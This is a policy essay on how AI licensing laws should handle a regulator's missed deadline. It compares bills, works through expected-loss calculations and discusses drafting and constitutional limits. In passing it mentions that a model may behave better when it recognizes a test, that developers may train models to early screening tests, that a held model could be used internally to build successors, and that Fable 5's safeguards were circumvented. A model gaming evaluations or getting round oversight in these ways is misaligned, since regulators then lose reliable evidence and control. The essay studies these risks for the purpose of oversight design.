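California lawmakers introduced a package on December 7 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If the state is late finishing its rules, a moratorium with a fixed end date would let self-improving AI go ahead without them, while one that lasts until the rules are ready would continue indefinitely.

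California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state Senator Josh Becker proposed limits instead of a complete stop. Their Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may spend on AI that improves itself. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent checkers would verify the labs' monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

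Adjusting the cap quarterly gives the office four deadlines a year. The simplest default would be to keep the old cap in force after a missed deadline, but this would loosen the restriction in practice as labs added computing power. The cap is a share of a lab's computing power, so a lab that doubled its computing power could double the amount it used for self-improvement without exceeding the cap. A cap on the amount itself would tend to get tighter relative to the industry each time the office was late.

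### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

None of these American bills had become law by early December 2026. The federal government has been reviewing models under an executive order the White House issued at the start of June, which Khan describes as focused on voluntary preclearance. A voluntary order can suggest a timetable but can't create a default outcome, because a developer that is free to refuse a review is also free to release its model before the review ends.

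Practice seems to have become stricter than the order. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers have been waiting for permission that no statute requires. They may have good reason to wait, since a company that ignored the White House could lose government business or invite a harsher law.

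OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a delayed broad launch in 2026. No federal statute set a deadline for reviewing the model or a consequence for missing it. OpenAI could not have sued for a decision, because no statute required one, and it was legally free to release the model without waiting.

An informal wait lets officials take longer over a worrying model, and neither side has to defend a finding in court. But nobody outside can tell whether a model is late because the tests went badly, the reviewers were busy or the company wasn't ready. A published review deadline would at least help outsiders distinguish delays caused by busy reviewers from the other two kinds.

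### The texts compared

Dashes mark points that the accounts quoted above leave open.

| Text | Who decides | The clock | While the developer waits | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | European Commission | None for answering a developer's objection | It may sell the model but has extra duties | The duties continue |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | National authority | 30 days to answer a test plan | No testing | Approved, unless national law has no tacit approval |
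| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluates but cannot block | A deadline for the evaluation | No release | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | — | — | The government can reverse a deployment that fails |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, if Commerce petitions | — | Release allowed | Release allowed until the court blocks it |
| Senate bill 5616, first review | Under secretary at Commerce | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | Release allowed after testing and notice | Silent; release still allowed |
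| Senate bill 5616, second review | The same under secretary | 90 days from receipt of the request | No release | Silent; the ban continues |
| FRONTIER, July text | Under secretary writes the rules; licensed organizations assess developers | 180 days from enactment for the rules | No framework due for at least a year | Framework duties begin anyway; assessments cannot |
| FRONTIER, revised | Commerce regulator, using private assessors | — | — | Stronger state laws still apply |
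| MONITOR | Commerce regulator, using private assessors | — | No release | No release, unless another clause provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Most duties begin after 18 months | Until then, release allowed unless the Secretary orders a halt | — |
| Khanna's planned bill | — | Runs until federal safeguards exist | No self-improving AI | The ban continues |
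| California computing cap | State emergency services office | Every quarter | Research within the current cap | — |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal reviewers, if the developer agrees | Nothing binding on the developer | Release legally allowed | Release legally allowed |

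## Choosing between restriction and clearance

Several of these AI texts contain a default that their drafters may not have chosen deliberately. A legislature that wants to choose one has two main options. Automatic restriction keeps the system on hold and will idle some safe systems, while automatic clearance lets the developer go ahead and will release some dangerous ones. A short calculation shows how the choice depends on how likely and how serious each mistake is.

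### The expected loss from each default

Suppose the designated body has not decided by the deadline. Let p be the probability, given the lack of a decision, that the system has crossed the capability line. Let L be the loss from leaving a dangerous system unrestricted and C the loss from restricting a safe one, both in the same units. For simplicity, assume that restricting a dangerous system or clearing a safe one causes no loss.

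Restriction is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Clearance is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected loss is pL. Restriction has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If wrongly releasing a system would do 20 times as much damage as wrongly holding one (L = 20C), the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If it would do three times as much (L = 3C), the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. A legislature can therefore prefer restriction while believing that most of the systems it holds up are safe. Two legislators who disagree about the size of both losses can still agree on the default, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between them.

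### Silence as evidence

p covers only the systems on which the body missed its deadline. These may differ from the rest, so p may not equal the share of all notified systems that are dangerous.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notified systems are dangerous. The prior probability that a given system is dangerous, before considering the silence, is then 10%. If the body misses its deadline in 50% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones, it will be late with 50 dangerous systems and 180 safe ones, so p is 50 out of 230, or about 22%. If it instead misses the deadline in 10% of the dangerous cases and 40% of the safe ones, it will be late with 10 dangerous systems and 360 safe ones, so p is 10 out of 370, or about 3%.

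| When the body tends to be late | p after a missed deadline | Better default if L = 20C (threshold about 5%) | Better default if L = 3C (threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly with dangerous systems (50% against 20%) | About 22% | Restriction | Clearance, narrowly |
| Equally with both | 10% | Restriction | Clearance |
| Mostly with safe systems (10% against 40%) | About 3% | Clearance | Clearance |

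All these numbers are invented. They illustrate how the same prior and the same stakes can support either restriction or clearance as the default, depending on why the regulator is late.

Missed deadlines could be more common for dangerous systems or for safer ones. A system near the line takes longer to judge than one that is plainly weak. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still significantly uncertain. A developer with alarming results may also answer questions slowly. But a sensible regulator with too many cases will start with the ones that look worst and let the deadline pass on the rest, as the merger agencies do.

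The default probably affects which pattern appears. If a missed deadline clears a system, officials who care about safety will hurry to finish the suspicious cases. If it keeps the system on hold, those cases can wait, and the developers of safe systems will press for decisions. Clearance therefore tends to lower p, and restriction tends to raise it. A legislature that reviewed its law after five years might find that most late cases were safe under clearance, or that many were dangerous under restriction, and take either result as proof that it had chosen well, even though neither would show what would have happened under the other default.

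This sorting works only if officials can recognize a suspicious system quickly. It also fails when nearly every decision is late. If the body missed 90% of its deadlines, as EPA has done with new chemicals, it would be late with 900 of the 1,000 systems. Even if those included all 100 dangerous ones, p would be only 11%, barely above the 10% rate among all the systems, so a missed deadline would be weak evidence of danger.

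### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows the prior probability that an AI system has crossed a capability line, because no regulator has yet judged enough systems to supply a frequency, and experts' recent guesses about AI have been poor. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra's median guess was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

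Uncertainty about p matters less when L is much larger than C. If L = 20C, restriction is better at any p from 5% to 100%, so a legislature doesn't have to settle whether p is 15% or 40%. It does have to if L = 3C, because the better choice is then clearance at 15% but restriction at 40%.

Lopsided stakes cause a different problem when the possible loss is extreme. Some of the people who want a capability line fear the deaths of millions or worse. If L is a million times C, restriction is better whenever p exceeds about one in a million. No test could show that a new system is safer than that, so every system would stay on hold, including those nobody has reason to suspect. The body couldn't clear a system even after a careful review, because the chance of error would still be more than one in a million. An argument that rules out every release can't help anyone choose a rule for late decisions.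 Enthusiasts for AI can create the reverse problem by including the cure for a major disease in C.

The calculation also treats C as fixed, although a wrongful hold does more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose each day of a wrongful hold does the same damage, and a wrong release does as much as 1,800 of those days. If the body usually decides 90 days after its deadline, L is 20 times C and the threshold is about 5%. If it usually takes 600 days, L is only three times C and the threshold is 25%. With p at 22%, as in the first example, restriction is better if the hold lasts less than about 500 days.

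The length of the regulator's likely delay therefore matters as much as the danger of the systems. The case for restriction is much weaker if the legislature expects a backlog like EPA's, in which most new chemicals have waited more than a year, than if it expects decisions to be a few weeks late.

In reality, the daily cost would be high while the system was new and fall once better ones had replaced it. L would also fall as competitors' systems acquired the same ability, because keeping one system off the market would no longer stop people from getting that ability.

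The formula counts losses equally, no matter who suffers them. C falls mainly on the developer and its customers, while L may fall on people who never used the system and had no say in its release. Someone who thinks imposing a risk on strangers is worse than denying a company a profit will want a lower threshold than C/(C + L).

### The case for restriction

A hold that turns out to be unnecessary can be lifted at any time, but publishing a model's weights is permanent. This is the main reason to think L is much larger than C.

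Access through a developer's own servers is much easier to withdraw than published weights. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), describes how the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, which in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Irreversibility is therefore a much clearer reason for a hold on published weights than for a hold on paid access. But stopping a service doesn't undo what customers have already done with it, and this kind of order comes only after somebody has noticed a problem.

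Another argument is that the developer knows more than the regulator and can choose what to reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

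Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and the company had let an outsider see the private one. But a regulator relying on the public statement would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its staff believed. Outsiders who look only at released models face a similar problem. Mowshowitz points out that those models are consistent with an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

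If a missed deadline clears the system, the developer loses nothing by revealing its evidence late. If a missed deadline restricts the system, the developer can't proceed until the regulator is satisfied, so it has a reason to answer questions early and to design its own tests so that outsiders can check them. One objection is that many delays have nothing to do with the developer's cooperation. For example, a developer that has handed over all its evidence can't fix a shortage of government reviewers.

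### Penalty defaults

*Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that a default rule tells a court how to fill a gap in a contract, and that a penalty default fills it in a way that at least one party would not want. The aim is to make that party reveal information by asking for a different term. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in an article on incomplete contracts.

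The usual illustration is an English case from 1854. A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who would copy it. The miller could not recover his lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft. Under that rule, a customer who stands to lose a lot from a late delivery has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. The rule puts the loss on the customer because the customer is the one who can prevent the misunderstanding.

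By the same reasoning, the default for a capability line should work against whoever could best have prevented the missed deadline. If the body is late because the developer withheld test results, the developer caused the delay and the hold should continue. If the body is late because it has too few reviewers, the developer could not have prevented the delay, and holding its system punishes it for Congress's budget decision. About a third of the notices under review at EPA in April 2025 were waiting on the company, so a penalty default aimed at companies would have made sense only for that third.

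Under the contract, the miller could have avoided the penalty with one sentence to the carrier. A developer waiting for a license cannot end a hold by itself, however much it discloses, because an official still has to decide. Once the developer has answered every question, a continued hold gives it no further reason to cooperate.

Clearance can also be a penalty default, one that targets the regulator. Officials who fear blame for a disaster will work hard to avoid releasing a system they have not judged. But an official who wants the system released, or has orders to help the industry, will welcome the default. A legislature writing a law for the next twenty years can't know what future officials will want, so it can't know whether the penalty will work.

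Boardman reports that leading scholars have argued over which contract rules, if any, are penalty defaults. The same question arises in licensing, because a hold may serve to extract information or simply to prevent harm, and each purpose calls for a different design. A hold meant to extract information should end, or at least loosen, once the developer has supplied what the regulator reasonably asked for, whereas a hold meant to prevent harm should continue until someone has judged the system. A drafter who justifies a hold meant to prevent harm as a way to extract information will have trouble explaining why a fully cooperative developer is still waiting.

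### The case for clearance

Every day that a safe system stays switched off, people lose benefits it might have provided, such as a new drug, a software flaw caught before criminals found it, or cheaper ordinary work. The people who would have benefited usually never find out. Defenders of restriction can reply that the public still has earlier systems, so the loss is only the difference between the old system and the new one while the hold lasts. This is often a fair reply when the hold lasts a few months, but a poor one for a patient whose disease only the new system could have helped with.

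Supporters of clearance also point to foreign rivals, who don't have to wait for an American regulator. This argument is strongest against a hold on internal use, since a foreign laboratory could keep doing research with its best system while its American competitor could not. It is weaker against a hold on release, because a law could apply the same hold to foreign systems sold in the United States. And if an American developer released a dangerous system's weights, foreign rivals could download them.

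A more troubling objection is that a hold with no end date lets officials ban a system without ever justifying the ban. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, admits that government agencies can take years to decide, while new AI models appear every few months. One example in the memo is a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years before the FDA approved it in June 2026. Officials may also treat companies differently. According to Sexton, the directive against Fable 5 was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why.

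An automatic hold would start the same way for every developer, but an official would have to end it, and could do so quickly for a favored company while leaving its competitor waiting. Under clearance, an official who wanted to hurt the competitor would have to issue an order and defend it in court. Supporters of restriction can answer that a developer could sue over the delay, but the lawsuit may take longer than the system stays useful.

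If a missed deadline triggers restriction, a legislature hostile to AI could also stop the industry by cutting the regulator's budget. Clearance carries an equal danger, because a legislature friendly to the industry could end oversight with the same cut. Neither legislature would have to vote to change the law.

Khan sees the second danger in the clearance rule in OpenAI's blueprint, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI would presumably answer that the blueprint makes evaluations mandatory only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This condition protects the public at the start, but not if a later Congress lets the agency shrink.

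### Who gains from a late regulator

Under clearance, a developer that expects a bad finding gains if the regulator runs out of time. The industry has some reason to prefer a small regulator. Keeping one small is easier than repealing a law, because a budget cut attracts less attention and a legislator can defend it as a way to save money. Many people would be safer with a better-funded regulator, but they are unorganized and most have never heard of the regulator.

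The public record doesn't show AI developers trying to keep the regulator underfunded. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to fund CAISI properly and let it hire faster at competitive pay. Sexton reports that groups across the political spectrum want more money for the agency, and calls for at least $100 million a year, up from its current $15 million (the Associated Press gave a figure of $10 million). Khan thinks that even with $100 million, CAISI would struggle to match industry pay for the few people who can do the work. But under a clearance rule, a company can support a bigger budget at no risk, because it can release its model on time whether or not Congress agrees. Its lobbyists therefore have little reason to push for the increase.

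The best practical argument for restriction may be that the lobbyists with the most influence over the regulator's budget would need the regulator to function. Drug companies, which have to wait for the FDA's approval, already pay fees that fund its reviewers. But AI lobbyists would also want the regulator to approve their companies' systems, and an agency that depends on its applicants for money may find it harder to refuse them.

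Developers under restriction might also try to change the law instead of funding its implementation. After 2016, when chemical companies had to wait for EPA's decisions, they complained about staffing but also supported bills to narrow what EPA could consider.

Other groups would gain from slow decisions under restriction. A company with a system already on the market benefits while a competitor's is on hold, and might urge the regulator to be thorough. Activists who want to stop AI development would have no reason to help the regulator meet its deadlines. Officials might be comfortable not deciding, since the public rarely blames anyone for delaying a product it has never seen. These groups are probably weaker than the leading developers in a fight over the regulator's budget, but together they could still cause significant delays.

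### Ninety days at the current pace

The harm a hold does depends on how much changes while it lasts. A 90-day wait is trivial when building a bridge but serious when publishing a newspaper. For AI research, recent measurements of the pace of change vary widely depending on what they track.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results. Each model worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model could only propose experiments. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

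The models received two scores. The first is how much computing a model needs to match the expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The second score is how good a model's final result is, regardless of the computing it used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

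*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a third rate, from METR's November update, in which the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If these trends continue, the best available systems would change during a hold as follows.

| Measure | Doubling time | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in using computing for experiments | 3.0 months | 2 times | 16 times |
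| Length of task completed | 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Quality of the final research result | 14.6 months | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |

A 90-day hold is long by the first two measures but short by the third. The measure a law uses for its capability line also affects how quickly the regulator needs to decide. If the line were based on efficiency, a system well below it at the start of a review could have a successor above it by the end. The quality of results would change much less in that time, so a regulator applying a line based on quality could take longer to decide.

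There are reasons to discount the faster rates. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, clear scoring. The models' efficiency roughly halved on four of them when the researchers withheld the scoring method, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

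METR's estimate for Anthropic is uncertain in the same way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. A 90-day hold would then forgo 126 days of progress at the old rate instead of 171. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If it does accelerate, a hold that Congress fixes at 90 days will forgo more progress each year.

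For a developer, 90 days is about one generation of models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a 90-day hold starting on the older model's release date would have ended about two weeks after the newer one appeared. During a hold, the developer could still get more out of its existing systems. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0, an older model, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, equal to about 1.4 months of progress, at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval includes no gain at all, but if the estimate is right, a developer could make up for nearly half of a 90-day hold this way.

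Ninety days is very little time for a regulator. METR needed almost all of that time to study one company, and AI may not help evaluators as much as it helps developers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. People still have to judge what to test and what the results mean. Because developers' work is speeding up and regulators' work is not, a deadline that is already tight will probably become harder to meet.

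A 90-day hold therefore seems bearable for most developers, though it is barely long enough for a review. Extending it once, to 180 days, would put the developer about two generations behind. After a year, if the current trend continued, the held system would be competing with others 16 times as efficient at research, and clearing it would be worth almost nothing. The pace of AI is a good argument against holding a system until the body decides, however long that takes, but a much weaker one against holding it for a few months.

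## Drafting a default clause

If a hold of a few months is bearable but an endless one is not, the clause that creates the hold must specify its end as carefully as its start. The closest template is section 8 of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order requires a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding for each renewal.

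Section 8 also sets a default for a late decision. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and rule, and can't issue a final order before ruling. If the Secretary hasn't ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the developer may go ahead. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

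Unlike an emergency order, a hold at a capability line begins without an official deciding to act, but the drafters still had to settle many of the same details.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The deadline should run from a date that the designated body can't postpone. The day the body receives the developer's notice is therefore better than the day it "accepts" the notice, which is the wording in Senate bill 5616. The duty to send the notice should be triggered by something the developer can check for itself, such as an amount of training computation or a score on a named test.

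The notice also has to arrive before the developer starts using the system internally. That moment is hard to define, because developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout its training. A drafter could define it as the first time any version produces work that the developer keeps, such as code added to the developer's own software.

The clause should define a complete file by a fixed list of items, which might include test results, a description of safeguards, a record of internal use, and access to the model both with and without its safeguards. The regulator can add items by rule, but only for later notices. If the regulator doesn't name a missing item within, say, ten days, the file should count as complete, as building applications do in California.

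The developer should submit this file in confidence. An article in Lawfare on AI transparency laws warns that requiring companies to publish information about their systems can raise free speech problems. A confidential filing should raise fewer, but outsiders can't check whether it is complete.

The body should be able to stop the clock only for an item on the list, and no more than once or twice. A refusal to give evaluators access needs a separate rule, because a developer could refuse more times than the body is allowed to stop the clock. An independent hearing officer could stop the clock for as long as the refusal lasts.

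The clause also needs a rule for updates to the model. FRONTIER's emergency orders automatically cover later versions that the developer makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. If a review worked the same way, an update would not restart the regulator's deadline unless the developer asked for a new review.

A single fixed-length extension is reasonable if the regulator publishes its reasons. The extension must also be the only way to prolong the hold. Otherwise, officials will miss the deadline without extending it, as EPA did with new chemicals. The drafter has to decide whether a staff shortage counts as a reason. If it does, the extended period will probably become the normal one.

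### What the hold covers

If the law bans only the release of the system, the developer can still run thousands of copies on its own computers from day 1. Those copies can write training code, design experiments, produce practice problems and grade another model's answers. By day 90, the developer may have a successor and no longer need to sell the system under review. The successor requires a new notice and its release is also put on hold, but it can help build the next system in the meantime. All of this is legal, even though the regulator has never issued a decision on the systems doing the research.

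A hold therefore has to cover internal use, as FRONTIER's emergency orders can. Those orders also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. They might not apply to a successor if the restricted model only chose the experiments and wrote the training software, because the successor was not trained on that software. A ban on using the restricted model to help build another model would cover this case.

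Whether the clause should allow further training is harder to decide. If the developer keeps training the system during the review, evaluators are testing a system that is still changing, and it could cross the capability line before they finish. But a complete ban on training would stop the developer from fixing problems the evaluators had found. The clause could allow training that makes the system safer, provided the developer reports it.

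The same model can do more when it runs longer or in more copies, so a limit on added computing power becomes important once the hold loosens. During a full hold, the developer runs the model only for testing, so a separate limit is unnecessary.

A hold that covers internal use as well as release is harder to enforce, because internal use is much less visible. FRONTIER sets a penalty of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, but this would deter a company only if it expected someone to check for violations.

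### Defaults between a hold and clearance

When the period ends without a decision, the law doesn't have to choose between a full hold and full clearance.

A default clause could allow limited access, much as the 1984 soft hammer allowed limited disposal. The developer might serve vetted customers from its own computers but not publish the weights. FRONTIER lets the Secretary tailor an order by user, purpose, means of access or safeguard. But limiting the number of people does little to limit research, since one engineer can direct thousands of copies of a model, so internal use needs a cap on computing power instead. Someone also has to decide which customers to trust, and large companies will find it easier to qualify.

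A temporary hold that expires unless officials renew it puts the burden of acting on the government. An overworked regulator may let the hold on a dangerous system expire because it has no time to write a new finding. But a regulator determined to keep a system restricted may renew the hold indefinitely. Under FRONTIER, a provisional order, a final order and three renewals could restrict a model for 405 days. A cap on renewals prevents indefinite holds, but it also frees a system that is still dangerous when the last renewal runs out.

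The law could transfer the case to a named official or a second panel. It should provide that the official "shall" decide, and name a substitute in case the office is vacant. An official may lack the expertise and face political pressure, while a second panel would compete for the few people qualified to serve on the first.

A tie-breaker helps only if enough members have voted to produce a tie. It also concentrates power, because three members of a six-member panel can send any case to the tie-breaker by voting together. A tie-breaker who joins at the end will know little about the evidence, so an alternate should follow each case from the start.

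Finally, the default could depend on preliminary evidence. A missed deadline would clear the system if early tests showed little sign of danger and keep it on hold if the results were worrying. This follows from the threshold formula, since early tests change the probability that the system is dangerous. Under a related mechanism in FRONTIER, a private assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

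Sorting systems by early evidence is itself a decision, and it can also be made late. Developers will train their models to do well on the early tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. The sorting should therefore be quick and rely on several kinds of evidence, and it should have its own default for systems that nobody has sorted yet.

### Ending the hold and challenging it

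A hold should end when the body decides, when the hold's time limit runs out, or when the developer fixes the problem. FRONTIER requires each emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. The bill sets no consequence if the Secretary misses that deadline, so the order continues until it lapses. A default clause should also set the outcome for missing any smaller deadline it contains.

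The clause should also provide that a default is not an approval. To avoid the confusion over the boiler standards, it should provide that a decision counts as no decision if a court sets it aside.

Under FRONTIER, only the developer can request a hearing or ask the Secretary to lift an order. Lawsuits go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days, and suing doesn't suspend the order. If a missed deadline clears a system, outsiders who can show standing, such as a state with costs of its own, should also be able to challenge it. A public register would let them see when a deadline had passed.

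FRONTIER would make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. If a later capability law omitted the reference, developers could argue that its hold was unenforceable.

### Free speech and licensing delays

In the United States, a developer would probably challenge a hold under the First Amendment. If releasing a model or its code counts as speech, the hold is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens.

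The main case on delay is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the system. It held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, specified period, that the censor must prove the film is unprotected, and that the court must rule promptly.

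*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to decide, but could not approve a business until other officials had inspected it, and the inspectors had no deadline. The Supreme Court ruled against the city. Justice O'Connor's lead opinion required a decision within a reasonable time and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to file the lawsuit.

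An automatic restriction that lasts until the regulator decides would have the same defect as the Dallas ordinance. A law that gave the regulator 90 days but didn't count time spent waiting for private testers might have it too, if the testers had no deadline.

Even 90 days may be too long. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A regulator could answer that AI reviews take longer, since METR needed 85 days to study one company and a censor can watch a film in two hours. No court has decided how much extra time, if any, that would justify.

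The government could cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) to argue that it need not follow *Freedman*. Activists who wanted to hold rallies for marijuana legalization challenged Chicago's permit rule for large park events. The Supreme Court unanimously held that *Freedman*'s safeguards did not apply because the rule applied regardless of what speakers planned to say. Such a rule needs only adequate standards and effective court review. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* states the general principle that permits are allowed when officials' discretion is limited to the time, place and manner of speech. But Chicago had to answer within 14 days, extendable once by another 14, so *Thomas* only weakly supports a permit system with no deadline.

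Whether *Thomas* would cover a capability line may depend on the capability. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that a test for dangerous biological knowledge examines text. A court might therefore treat it as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution and did not require proof of an imminent attack. A line based on automating AI research is easier to defend as neutral, because the test measures how much work a system can do rather than the content of its output.

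### Whether a model is speech

All of this matters only if a model counts as speech. Developers often cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (originally *Bernstein v. Department of State*). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a government license to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, finding that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another.

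The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place, so the decision binds no court. The panel lacked evidence about object code, the version that machines read, and expressly left open whether it is protected. Mark and Scher misread the decision as denying that protection, and it gives neither side much help with model weights.

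A February 2026 ruling from the Third Circuit helps regulators more. Defense Distributed had challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give unlicensed people files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. In the opinion, which the company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reproduces, Judge Krause held that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. Anyone claiming protection must show that the use in question communicates ideas. A court should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why.

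Krause did not decide whether the gun files were speech. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did, even after the trial judge invited it to. The case may go further, since the Supreme Court asked New Jersey to respond to the company's appeal, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

Under Krause's test, weights look functional because they are billions of numbers that a computer executes and nobody reads. A Lawfare article argues that weights work only as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, but they think the training algorithms are probably protected because engineers write, read and discuss them.

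Others consider whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive those outputs whatever their source, and that a developer's choices of training data and guardrails are editorial decisions like a newspaper's. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, makes a similar argument about Claude on the grounds that Anthropic's employees write a constitution of values and train the model on it. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, wants courts to apply their most demanding test to such regulations. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and warns that treating them as protected would threaten safety laws. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge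 in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

These arguments are strongest against a ban on releasing a chatbot and weakest against a limit on internal research, because a company that runs a model to write its own software isn't publishing anything. A ban on publishing papers or source code would invite the challenge that Bernstein won, though the court later withdrew its opinion. A careful clause would therefore restrict running and releasing the system and leave publications alone. It would also set an end date and allow quick court review, in case judges decide that *Freedman* applies.

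The government's current informal reviews have neither. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls them a de facto licensing system. If releasing a model is speech, an informal license with no deadline is harder to defend than a statutory one.

### The right to a prompt hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing. Mark and Scher consider this a negligible obstacle to AI licensing, but advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company's claim is weak if it has never had permission to release a system, and stronger if it must switch off a system it already uses.

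The government may sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because the state didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, so the trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

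In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a longer wait. Regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the law gave them up to 90 days after he requested a hearing to issue a decision. The indictment gave some assurance that the suspension was justified. An automatic AI hold rests only on the developer's own notice, so a court might want a faster hearing. The hearing could cover only whether the system meets the trigger and whether looser conditions would be enough.

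### A model clause

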